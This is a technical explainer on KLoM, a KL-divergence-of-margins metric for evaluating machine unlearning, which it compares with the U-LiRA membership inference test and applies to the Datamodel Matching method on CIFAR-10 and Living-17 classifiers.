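# KLoM: Evaluating Machine Unlearning by the KL Divergence of Margins

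## Why was a new measure of unlearning needed?

KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", scores machine unlearning, which tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. A low score means that the unlearned models' outputs resemble those of models trained without those examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced KLoM along with a new unlearning method. The field already had a demanding test called U-LiRA, and most of the argument for KLoM concerns unlearning failures that U-LiRA misses.

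Suppose a photo company has trained an image classifier on its users' pictures, and one user asks the company to delete hers. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that erasing the files may keep the data out of future models but doesn't remove its influence on existing ones, and that this influence can be strong enough for outsiders to extract information about individual training examples.

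The user's pictures are the forget set, and all the other training pictures are the retain set. Evaluators also keep a validation set, which is never used in training, to test how a model does on new examples. Training a new classifier from scratch on the retain set alone would certainly satisfy the request, because no step of the computation would have used her pictures. Researchers call a model retrained this way an oracle model, and they judge every method that requires less computation against it.

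The oracle also determines how much a model should forget. In a plain-language post about their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to unlearn the Harry Potter books. A developer could make the model perform badly on those books, but much of their text is ordinary English, so the model would probably get worse at ordinary English too. An oracle would still do well on many of the sentences, because other books contain similar ones. The target is therefore the error a retrained model would make on each example, rather than the largest possible error.

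Oracles are expensive to train. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 million dollars for training GPT-4, and deletion requests arrive over time, so a company would have to retrain repeatedly. A practical unlearning method therefore modifies the existing model to approximate an oracle at a small fraction of the cost.

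### What counts as unlearned

Training is partly random. The starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the examples go in, so the same data give a different model on every run. Write $S$ for the training data, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set, $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $\mathcal{A}(S)$ stands for a whole distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning, a notion that goes back to a 2019 paper by Ginart and colleagues, requires that for every forget set

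$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(S_R).$$

The $d$ means "in distribution". Training on everything and then unlearning $S_F$ produces any given model with the same probability as training only on $S_R$ from the start. An unlearned model doesn't have to equal any particular oracle, since oracles also differ from each other.

Neel and colleagues work with a looser version, (ε, δ)-unlearning, which borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. In the simplified form that Georgiev and colleagues use, two inequalities must hold for every forget set and every set $\mathcal{O}$ of models:

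$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S_R) \in \mathcal{O}] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S_R) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] + \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ can be any property of a model, such as labelling a particular photo "cat" with over 90% confidence. Suppose 20% of oracles have that property. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so the share of unlearned models with the property must lie between roughly 18% and 22%. A nonzero δ adds a small fixed allowance. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must match exactly.

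The original definition in *Descent-to-Delete* is broader because it covers long streams of additions and deletions and applies to the version of the model that the owner publishes. Neel and colleagues prove that their algorithms meet it, but only for convex models, whose loss has no suboptimal local minima for training to get stuck in. Deep networks don't have convex losses. Exact schemes for them exist, including one that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate network on each, and retrains only the networks whose shards held deleted examples. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) describe sharding as giving up some utility so that deletion takes less compute, and they count only a handful of recent methods with proofs for genuinely nonconvex losses. The other methods for deep networks are heuristics, so they need to be tested.

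### Why the weights don't settle it

Checking the definition directly would require comparing two distributions over weights, in a space with millions or billions of dimensions, for every plausible forget set. Georgiev and colleagues doubt that a large model can fully satisfy the definition.

Hayes and colleagues explain why the distance between one unlearned network's weights and one oracle's weights is a poor measure of unlearning, even though it seems easy to compute. Reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights a great deal without changing the function it computes. Two training runs on identical data can also end far apart because of different random starts. And it isn't obvious what distance would count as small enough.

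Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that matching weights don't prove unlearning either. A network learns in small steps, each based on the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can give nearly the same average. A dishonest owner can take the log of a training run, find every step that used the deleted photo, and substitute a batch without the photo that would have produced almost the same update. The altered log then shows a plausible way to reach the same weights without the photo. Under any definition based only on weights, the photo counts as unlearned even though the owner hasn't changed the model. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, and they want outsiders to audit the process.

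Hayes and colleagues stress that training is random. One unlearned model and one oracle can therefore agree or differ by luck. To test a claim about what an algorithm tends to produce, an evaluator has to run both procedures many times and compare the two distributions of results.

In practice, evaluators compare the distributions of models' outputs instead of their weights. If two distributions of models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, so is anything computed from them. Outputs that an attacker can tell apart therefore refute a claim of indistinguishability, but outputs that look alike don't prove it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues have built a formal audit on this asymmetry. Their auditor trains a model on the retain set plus a random half of some candidate batches, has the algorithm unlearn that half, and then guesses from the resulting model which batches they were. More accurate guesses give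 a higher lower bound on ε. Methods with proven guarantees got very small bounds. Heuristics such as fine-tuning on the retain set often got bounds above 50 or 60, which guarantee nothing, since $e^{50}$ is about 5 × 10²¹.

### How U-LiRA works

Most tests of unlearning adapt the membership inference attack, in which an attacker looks at a model's output on an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. In the unlearning version, the attacker guesses whether the model unlearned the example or never trained on it. If the attacker does no better than chance, that suggests the unlearning worked, unless the attack is weak. Hayes and colleagues argued that the usual attacks were weak because they applied one rule to all examples, although some images are much easier to learn and unlearn than others.

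U-LiRA makes a separate rule for each example. Hayes and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, as follows:

1. Train 256 base models, each on a random half of the training images.
2. For each base model, draw 40 random forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, and run the unlearning algorithm on each. This gives 10,240 unlearned models.
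3. Set 5,120 of them aside as targets. The other 5,120 are "shadow models", from which the attacker finds out what outputs normally look like.
4. For each image in the class, collect 128 shadow models that unlearned it and 128 that never trained on it. Take each model's confidence $p$ in the correct label, rescale it as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to each group.
5. Give the attacker a target model's rescaled output $o$ on an image, and compute

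$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where the subscript 1 marks the curve for models that unlearned the image and 0 the curve for models that never trained on it. Above one half, the attacker guesses "unlearned".

Each target faces equal numbers of unlearned and never-used images. The score is the share of correct guesses, averaged over all the targets, and the ideal is 50%, a coin toss. (On paper, U-LiRA builds the second curve from models retrained without the image. In this run those models had been through unlearning too, only of other images.)

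U-LiRA, a stricter attack, showed that the two strongest unlearning methods were further from success than the older attacks suggested. With no unlearning, U-LiRA and the best older attack both scored over 78%. Against the two strongest methods, the older attack scored below 55%, while U-LiRA's edge over chance was two to three times as large. U-LiRA has remained a reference test, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports it as a state-of-the-art attack alongside the older ones.

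### A perfect score for a ruined model

Georgiev and colleagues illustrate their objection with a deliberately absurd unlearning method, which returns a model with a margin of 7 on every example, whatever the request. The margin is a single number that measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others, and it serves the same purpose here as U-LiRA's rescaled confidence. The margins of real oracles vary from image to image and from run to run, so this method should score badly on any sensible measure.

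U-LiRA gives this method the same score as perfect unlearning. The curve for "unlearned" is a spike at 7, while the curve for "never trained on", built from retrained models, spreads over ordinary margins. The attacker therefore guesses "unlearned" whenever the output is 7. The target outputs 7 both for images it unlearned and for images it never trained on, so the attacker is right about 100% of the time on the first group and about 0% on the second. The average is 50%, the score of perfect unlearning. Hayes and colleagues used a comparison group that takes less compute, and it leads to the same score because both curves are spikes at 7 and the attacker can't tell them apart.

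*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls one assumption critical to U-LiRA, namely that the unlearned model behaves much like a retrained one on examples outside the training data. This assumption is a weakness because it fails for a ruined model, which can still pass the test. U-LiRA checks whether a model behaves similarly on two groups of images, and a model can do so by performing badly on both. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues has the same gap because it in effect compares unlearned models with one another. If a method always returned the same useless model, their auditor could only guess at random.

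One can reply that evaluators also check accuracy. Hayes and colleagues list it as a separate goal, and they discarded runs that failed the unlearning algorithm's own success criteria. Such checks would catch a random classifier, which is Georgiev and colleagues' other version of the example. They wouldn't catch the margin-7 model, which, taken literally, classifies every image correctly, but that model exists only in a thought experiment.

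Their CIFAR-10 result is harder to dismiss because it involves a method people use. Gradient ascent unlearns by updating the model to raise its loss, or error, on the forget set. When Georgiev and colleagues raised the learning rate past its best value, U-LiRA accuracy fell to nearly 50%, but the model lost about 20% of its validation accuracy. The oversized updates damage the model everywhere, so the contrast that the attacker needs disappears. Someone who reads only the U-LiRA number will pick the worse setting, and even someone who reads both numbers has to decide, without guidance from the test, how much lost accuracy a better U-LiRA score is worth.

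U-LiRA does detect some overshooting. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on data that included 100 random strings, and then unlearned the strings. The attack's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes but returned to its original level by the tenth, because the model had changed so much on those strings that the attack could distinguish them again. The score therefore reflects damage concentrated on the forget set but misses damage spread evenly across all data.

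For each example, KLoM measures the distance between the oracles' margins and the unlearned models' margins. In principle, a constant margin of 7 then scores badly, because the oracles' margins aren't all 7. KLoM is also closer to the formal definition of unlearning, which compares unlearned models with retrained ones and doesn't involve validation examples.

### The rest of the comparison

Georgiev and colleagues give further reasons for preferring KLoM, and the best supported is that it doesn't assume that models' outputs follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues had themselves shown that this assumption can fail. They constructed a case in which the unlearned models' outputs form two humps, with nearly the same mean and variance as the comparison group. The Gaussian attack scored about 58%, while an attack that follows the shape of the data scored nearly 80%. For a real CIFAR-10 image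 with a skewed, long-tailed distribution, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. A poor fit can make unlearning look better than it is. It is unclear how often this happens. Georgiev and colleagues call the assumption reasonable but imperfect, and they don't know how much error it introduces.

KLoM also scores every example, which shows whether a method is mediocre throughout or fine on most examples and terrible on a few. U-LiRA's main figure is a single accuracy computed from yes-or-no guesses, but each guess is based on a probability for a particular example, so the two measures seem to differ a little less than their main figures suggest. Hayes and colleagues used those probabilities to show that every method they tested left some images more exposed after unlearning than before. However, the probabilities don't measure how far a model is from an oracle.

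The practical version of U-LiRA draws forget sets at random from a pool, because each image has to appear in enough of them. Real unlearning requests are rarely random, since one user's photos tend to resemble each other. KLoM repeats the training and unlearning with one fixed forget set, so the set can be a coherent group, such as dogs that all face the same way.

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge two advantages of U-LiRA. KLoM estimates its distributions by sorting margins into bins that somebody has to choose, while U-LiRA assumes a bell curve and needs no bins. U-LiRA also evaluates each model separately before averaging, whereas KLoM evaluates only the algorithm as a whole. That difference matters to the user with the photos because the company will release one particular model. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same image and differed only in the order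 of their training batches. The attacker correctly recognised the image as unlearned in 90 of them and missed it in the other ten.

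## How is a KLoM score computed?

KLoM is a looser version of (ε, δ)-unlearning, the definition that compares unlearned models with retrained ones. Georgiev and colleagues start by rewriting that definition as a limit on a distance:

$$\Delta_\delta\big(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F),\ \text{safe}(S_F)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\text{safe}(S_F)$ is a distribution of models that never trained on the forget set, and $\Delta_\delta$ measures how far the unlearned models are from it. If the safe models are oracles and the distance is the "max divergence", this is the original definition. KLoM uses a different distance, lets the evaluator choose the safe models, and compares the models' outputs instead of their weights.

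### An average instead of a worst case

When δ is zero, the max divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest value of $\ln\frac{P(\mathcal{O})}{Q(\mathcal{O})}$ over every property $\mathcal{O}$ that a model could have. One badly mismatched property is enough to make it large. The KL divergence is an average. If $P$ and $Q$ give the shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ to the $i$-th outcome on a list, then

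$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The sum weights each outcome's log ratio by the outcome's probability under $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Georgiev and colleagues replaced a worst-case divergence with KL divergence because KL divergence is easier to estimate. The worst case might occur in only one model out of ten thousand, and training enough models to observe it is impractical.

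The price is the worst-case guarantee. Suppose one unlearned model in 1,000 has some telltale property, against one oracle in 100,000. The ratio is 100, so with δ = 0 the definition holds only if ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. The KL divergence from the oracles to the unlearned models is only about 0.0009. (A δ of 0.001 would excuse the same property, so KLoM gives up less compared with the version that has a δ.)

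A low KL divergence still limits how much the two groups can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any property can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This is a weak guarantee for someone who wants her photos forgotten, since a divergence of 0.1 allows a gap of 22 percentage points.

Georgiev and colleagues mention a middle way, the Rényi divergence. It has an adjustable order α: close to 1 it behaves like the KL divergence, and as α grows it approaches the max divergence. Its attraction is a conversion, for which they cite a 2017 paper by Ilya Mironov. If the Rényi divergence of order α is at most $r$ in both directions, then the two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable with

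$$\varepsilon = r + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

For example, with α = 10, $r$ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 2.3. As α falls towards 1, the second term grows without limit, so a KL score has no such conversion. A Rényi version of KLoM would therefore connect more directly to the formal definition, though only for the outputs the evaluator measured. They didn't adopt it, and the version they published at ICLR 2025 leaves the remark out of the main text.

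### Choosing the reference and the outputs

Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of safe models "somewhat arbitrary". They argue that any distribution works if it doesn't depend on the forget set and produces useful models. An evaluator could use models from a different training algorithm, or ensembles of several retrained models. The usefulness condition excludes random classifiers, which also don't depend on the forget set.

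If the safe models come from a different training algorithm, a model retrained perfectly with the original algorithm will generally not score zero, so scores computed against different references aren't comparable. Georgiev and colleagues use ordinary oracles unless they state otherwise, as does the rest of this section.

Like U-LiRA, KLoM compares outputs, one example at a time. Write $f_x$ for the function that takes a model and returns its output on example $x$. The score for that example is

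$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_x(\text{safe}(S_F)) \,\|\, f_x(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F))\big).$$

(The published formula has $f_x$ only on the unlearned side, but the published algorithm applies it to both.)

### The margin

The output is the classifier's margin. Georgiev and colleagues don't give a formula for it, and two earlier papers by overlapping teams define it differently from each other. Both earlier papers are about predicting how a model's outputs would change with different training data.

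Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, start from the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. With $z_y$ for the correct class's logit, their margin is

$$z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j,$$

the correct logit minus the highest incorrect one. It is positive exactly when the model classifies the example correctly. They preferred it to a plain right-or-wrong record partly because that record ignores how confident the model was.

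Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use the log odds of the correct class, the same rescaling of confidence as in U-LiRA:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_y - \log\sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}.$$

This version of the margin accounts for all the wrong classes, not just the strongest. It is positive only when the model gives the correct class more than half the probability, so a correct answer at 40% confidence has a negative margin. Park and colleagues describe the older formula as an approximation to theirs.

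Suppose a network gives a photo of a dog a logit of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The older margin is 5 − 3 = 2. The probability of "dog" is about 84%, so the log odds are about 1.7. With ten classes, the two formulas differ by at most ln 9, or about 2.2, and they nearly agree when one wrong class has a much higher logit than the other wrong classes. Whether a gap of that size affects a KLoM score depends mostly on the width of the bins.

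### The procedure

With their default settings, Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM for one forget set as follows:

1. Train 100 oracles from scratch on the retain set.
2. Train 100 models on all the training data, then run the unlearning algorithm on each of them.
3. Take an example from the forget, retain or validation set, and compute its margin under all 200 models.
4. Clip the margins to the range from −100 to 100.
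5. Sort the margins into 20 bins, separately for the oracles and the unlearned models, and turn the counts into shares.
6. Wherever one group has models in a bin and the other has none, replace the zero with 0.00001.
7. Compute the KL divergence with the oracles' shares as $P$ and the unlearned models' shares as $Q$.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every other example.

Some unlearning methods produce extremely large margins, so KLoM clips them. For example, a margin of 5,000 is reduced to 100. Georgiev and colleagues name SCRUB as one such method. It pushes the model away from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping it close to its old predictions on the retain set.

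The small stand-in value in step 6 keeps the divergence finite. Without it, a bin that contains oracles but no unlearned models would cause a division by zero inside the logarithm.

KLoM produces one score for each of thousands of examples, so the scores have to be summarised. Georgiev and colleagues mostly report the 95th percentile within each of the three sets, which is the score that only the worst 5% of examples exceed. Their main chart also has a column labelled "Average", which, according to the ICLR version, is a weighted average of the three 95th percentiles, not the average score of an example. Elsewhere they use means, 85th percentiles and 99th percentiles, so a KLoM figure means little unless the statistic and the set are stated.

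### How wide are the bins?

The published description is unclear about whether the 20 bins divide the whole range from −100 to 100 or only the range that the margins cover.

If the bins divide the whole range, each is 10 units wide, which is very coarse. Georgiev and colleagues plot the margins for four sample CIFAR-10 images on axes that run from about −10 to 15, so nearly all of those margins would land in three bins. Margins of 1 and 9, which as log odds mean confidences of 73% and 99.99%, would share a bin, while margins of −0.1 and 0.1, which mean 47.5% and 52.5%, would fall in different bins.

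Bins that wide would also undercut the main argument for KLoM, because the absurd method that always returns a margin of 7 would score exactly zero on any image whose oracle margins all lie between 0 and 10.

If the bins cover only the observed margins, they are much finer. An image with margins between 2 and 8 would get bins 0.3 units wide, and a constant margin of 7 would score badly, as it should. But the bin width then varies from example to example, and one stray margin can widen the bins for all the others. Clipping the margins keeps the bins from being wider than 10 units. The two groups also have to share the same bin edges, because otherwise an algorithm that added 5 to every margin could score zero.

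The KL divergence doesn't depend on the order of the bins, whatever their width. If every oracle's margin falls in one bin and every unlearned model's margin falls in another, the score is the same whether the bins are adjacent or at opposite ends of the range. KLoM therefore measures how much the two sets of margins overlap, but not how far apart they are once they no longer overlap.

### A worked example

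The numbers from here on are illustrations calculated from the default settings, not published results. They use natural logarithms, which is consistent with the maximum score Georgiev and colleagues report.

Suppose the margins for one photo occupy only three bins: low, middle and high. Of the 100 oracles, 20 fall in the low bin, 60 in the middle and 20 in the high one. The unlearned models split 10, 50 and 40. Then

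$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.139 + 0.109 - 0.139 \approx 0.11.$$

Individual terms can be negative, as the last one is here, but the total can't be, apart from a tiny error that the stand-in value introduces.

Now let the unlearned models split 0, 60 and 40. The match in the middle bin has become perfect, but the low bin is empty, so its share becomes 0.00001:

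$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.00001} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 1.98 + 0 - 0.14 = 1.84.$$

The score is about 17 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from one empty bin. If a single unlearned model moves from the high bin back to the low one, the score drops to 0.47.

That is a lot of weight to put on one model out of a hundred. An empty bin is only weak evidence that the algorithm never puts models there. If it put 3% of models in the bin, about 1 in 20 batches of 100 would still have none there. The stand-in value treats the true share as 0.001%. A larger value would make the score vary less, but it would also lower the penalty when the algorithm really never puts models in the bin.

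The stand-in value sets the ceiling too. The worst possible result puts all the oracles in one bin and none of the unlearned models there, which gives

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.00001} = \ln(10^5) \approx 11.5.$$

Georgiev and colleagues round this to about 12. They write that changing the number of bins would also change the cap, but the cap calculated here doesn't depend on the number of bins. That number does affect the score a real example can reach. If the oracles' margins are spread evenly over ten bins and the unlearned models' margins all fall outside them, the score is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. Complete separation therefore gives a lower score on photos where the oracles' margins are more spread out.

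### Why the order matters

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KLoM puts the oracles first, which weights each bin by the number of oracles in it. Unlearned models in a bin with no oracles add almost nothing to the score directly. They raise it only because they are missing from the bins where the oracles are.

Suppose all the oracles fall in one bin, and some of the unlearned models fall together in a different one. The two orders then give very different scores:

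| Unlearned models outside the oracles' bin | Oracles first (KLoM) | Unlearned models first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.06 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 10.04 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 11.34 |
| 100% | 11.51 | 11.51 |

When half the unlearned models behave in a way that no oracle does, KLoM is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would give about 5.1. The company in the photo example will release one unlearned model, which has a 50% chance of behaving unlike any oracle on this photo. A score of 0.69 makes that problem look small.

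In a comparison of learning rates, Georgiev and colleagues counted unlearning as "reasonable" if the 85th-percentile score was below 6, a threshold they call arbitrary. In the second-to-last row, 99 out of 100 unlearned models could have margins that no oracle ever has, and the photo would still score below 6.

The chosen order gives a high score to an algorithm that reproduces only part of what oracles do. If the oracles split evenly between two bins and all the unlearned models fall in one of them, KLoM is about 5.1, while the reverse order gives 0.69. The formal definition has an inequality for each direction, so it covers both failures. An evaluator could compute both orders from the same 200 margins without training more models.

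### What perfect unlearning scores

Even an ideal algorithm, whose models have exactly the same distribution as the oracles, would have a measured KLoM score above zero. Two random batches of 100 models never fill the bins in quite the same way, and any mismatch makes the KL divergence positive.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate when every bin is well filled. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared gaps between the shares, each divided by the true share:

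$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\hat p_i - \hat q_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

With $N$ oracles and $M$ unlearned models, the average squared gap in bin $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$. Dividing by $p_i$ and adding up over $B$ bins gives an expected score of

$$\frac{B-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

With 20 bins and 100 models on each side, a perfect method would have an average score of about 9.5 × 0.02 = 0.19 and a 95th percentile of about 0.30. A method that scores 0.3 at the 95th percentile might therefore be perfect. Doubling the number of models on both sides would halve these figures.

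Real margins rarely fill 20 bins evenly, so the score from noise alone can be lower or higher than if they did. If the margins occupy only three bins, as they might with bins 10 units wide, the expected score is 0.02. If the bins are narrow, the outermost ones hold only a model or two, and some will by chance contain an oracle but no unlearned model. Each such bin adds 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07, to the score. With only ten models on each side, one such bin would add 0.92.

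An evaluator can measure the noise by training a second batch of oracles and scoring it against the first as if it came from an unlearning method. The resulting score then replaces zero as the baseline. Georgiev and colleagues include full retraining on their charts, and another method's score is best compared with that.

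## What has KLoM shown about unlearning methods, and who has used it?

In KLoM's first results, Georgiev and colleagues found that the older, commonly used unlearning methods often scored worse overall than the trained model with no unlearning. Their own method, Datamodel Matching (DMM), came close to full retraining.

### The 2024 experiments

The experiments used a small image classifier, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10, and a larger one, ResNet-18, trained on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

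CIFAR-10 had nine forget sets. Three were random, with 10, 100 and either 500 or 1,000 images (the paper gives both figures for the largest). The other six were coherent groups of 10, 100 or 500 images. Georgiev and colleagues chose these by estimating how much each training image influences the model's output on every other, then picking images at the extremes of the main patterns in those estimates. Living-17 had one random set of 500 images and two sets of 200, each drawn from a single subgroup within a class. The researchers consider the coherent sets closer to real use, and harder than the common test of deleting a whole class.

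The older methods were gradient ascent, SCRUB and gradient descent (further training on the retain set). For reference, they also scored the original model with no unlearning and models retrained for only part of the usual time.

Gradient descent did very well on the retain and validation sets but barely changed the results on the forget set. A network that already fits the forget set doesn't lose that fit just by training longer on other images.

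Gradient ascent and SCRUB have what Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. These methods raise the loss on the forget set with no estimate of what an oracle's loss would be, and the right stopping point differs from image to image. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images through a SCRUB run, the model's outputs on many of them came close to the oracles' outputs and then overshot them. SCRUB was also hard to tune, because its KLoM scores were reasonable only within a less than tenfold range of learning rates.

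### Matching the oracles

DMM grew out of a thought experiment that Georgiev and colleagues call oracle matching. If a developer could look up an oracle's outputs, they could fine-tune the original model to shrink the squared difference between its logits and the oracle's, on all the forget images and a sample of the retained ones. This isn't practical, because a developer who has an oracle has no need to unlearn anything, but it tests whether a little fine-tuning can get a model to behave like an oracle.

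For the classifiers tested, oracle matching used less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

DMM replaces the oracle's outputs with predictions. The predictions come from a datamodel, which estimates how a model's output on one example depends on which examples were in the training data. The datamodels here are linear, so each training example $i$ simply adds some amount $\beta_i(x)$ to the output on $x$. To predict an oracle's output, DMM takes the original model's output and subtracts the contributions of the forget set:

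$$h(x) = f_x(\theta_0) - \sum_{i \in S_F} \beta_i(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model. If that model gives a photo a "dog" logit of 8, and the forget set contributed 3 of it, the target is 5. DMM then fine-tunes the model towards these targets. Each of the 100 models gets its own targets, since each starts from its own output, and this helps to preserve the variation between runs that KLoM compares.

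A developer could also skip the fine-tuning and return $h(x)$ as the answer. This variant, DM-Direct, also scored well on KLoM, although it leaves the original weights unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues point out that privacy may require deleting the original model, but DM-Direct cannot run without it.

KLoM's support for coherent forget sets helped Georgiev and colleagues find a weakness in a simpler datamodel that counts only each image's influence on itself. Using it made no difference to the scores on a random forget set, because random images mostly have little to do with each other. On a coherent set, the scores got worse, especially for the worst-matched images.

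DMM was weakest on the retain set, where the worst-matched images still deviated from the oracles. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting, which the oracles still have. They tested this on Living-17 by training new models with random crops and flips of the images, a standard way to reduce overfitting. With the same fine-tuning settings, the 95th-percentile score for oracle matching on the retain set fell from 2.88 to 0.62. They had left out crops and flips in the main experiments because earlier unlearning research did. The same unlearning procedure can therefore get very different KLoM scores depending on how the original models were trained.

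### What the compute figures leave out

The charts include only the fine-tuning. To estimate the datamodels for the main CIFAR-10 results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the training images. If training time is proportional to the number of images, that takes as long as 10,000 full retrainings.

If DMM then saves 95% of the compute for a retraining on each deletion request, a company would have to process about 10,500 requests before DMM used less total compute than retraining every time. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the break-even point to about 530 requests.

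They justify the omission by saying that the company does this work once and can spread it over many requests, and that leaving it out is standard in the field. That's fair, but they tested only single requests. They think the model could plausibly drift so far after too many updates that the datamodels would need recalibrating.

Georgiev and colleagues also ran DMM with TRAK, Park and colleagues' method for approximating influence, which took a thousandth of the compute. The KLoM scores got worse but were still much better than those of all the older methods. In another test, they varied the number of models used to estimate the datamodels from 1,000 to 40,000. With more models, the datamodels kept getting better at predicting the effect of random changes to the training data, but KLoM began to level off. The datamodels that take the most compute may therefore not be worth the extra compute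 for unlearning.

### Does a low score guarantee a useful model?

Georgiev and colleagues argue that KLoM needs no separate accuracy check because, if the oracles are accurate, an unlearned model with a low KLoM score must be accurate too "by definition". They still published the CIFAR-10 accuracies. For each method and forget set, they used the settings with the lowest 99th-percentile KLoM score on the forget set.

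| Method | Lowest accuracy over nine forget sets | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.92% | 88.48% |
| Gradient descent | 88.44% | 88.49% |
| SCRUB | 81.62% | 88.36% |
| DMM | 89.46% | 89.93% |
| Full retraining | 88.25% | 88.53% |

The 10.92% accuracy is for forget set 9, a coherent set of 500 images. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the gradient ascent setting with the best forget-set score, of those tried on that set, left the model barely better than chance.

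This shows that the forget-set score alone doesn't indicate whether a model is useful. It doesn't refute the claim, because the winning score may have been bad but better than the others, and a model that guesses at random should score terribly on the validation set. The argument works only if the validation scores are low as well, and even then "by definition" is too strong, since a low score above zero still allows a difference in accuracy.

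DMM's models, by contrast, have higher test accuracy than fully retrained models, averaging 89.7% over the nine forget sets against 88.5%. The extra accuracy may not be a problem, but it means the models don't match the oracles exactly. The ICLR version nevertheless says that DMM "matches" the oracles' test accuracy.

The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the original models or the test images than from unlearning. It is already 1.4 points on forget set 1, where DMM removes only ten random images out of 50,000 and should change almost nothing. A 95th-percentile validation score could easily miss a gap of this size. If 1.3% of the images went from always wrong to always right, they would all fit within the worst 5% that the percentile leaves out.

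### Is DMM marked on its own training target?

DMM fine-tunes a model to match predicted oracle logits, and KLoM compares margins, which are computed directly from the logits. None of the older methods optimized a target so close to the KLoM score, so the comparison may favor DMM.

DMM aims to match an oracle's outputs, which is reasonable because unlearning is supposed to reproduce them. The remaining concern is that DMM might match the oracles only on the examples it was trained on, or only in the respects that KLoM measures.

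The results on other examples mostly resolve the first half of that worry. Oracle matching also came close to the oracles on validation images, which no model had trained on. A sample of about 4% was enough to bring its outputs close to the oracles' on most of the retained images outside the sample. The same check isn't possible for the forget set, because the fine-tuning sample includes all of its images.

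Holding some forget images back might not work anyway. In a small linear-regression experiment, Georgiev and colleagues matched a model to the oracle using only retained examples, and it made negligible progress. The weight changes needed for unlearning were almost entirely in directions that the retained examples don't affect.

These checks all use KLoM, so they can't address the second half of the worry. U-LiRA could, since DMM doesn't train towards it. Georgiev and colleagues write that they also evaluated their algorithms with U-LiRA, in three settings with 50 base models each. But in their written discussion of the results, they mention only gradient ascent and give no figure for DMM. The evidence for DMM therefore comes mainly from KLoM.

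### Gradient ascent, tested again

At least two later papers report KLoM scores. Both test image classifiers and concentrate on methods that use gradient ascent. There may well be other papers that a search would miss, since a metric can appear only in an appendix and the paper that introduced KLoM has had two titles (the ICLR website lists it as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*).

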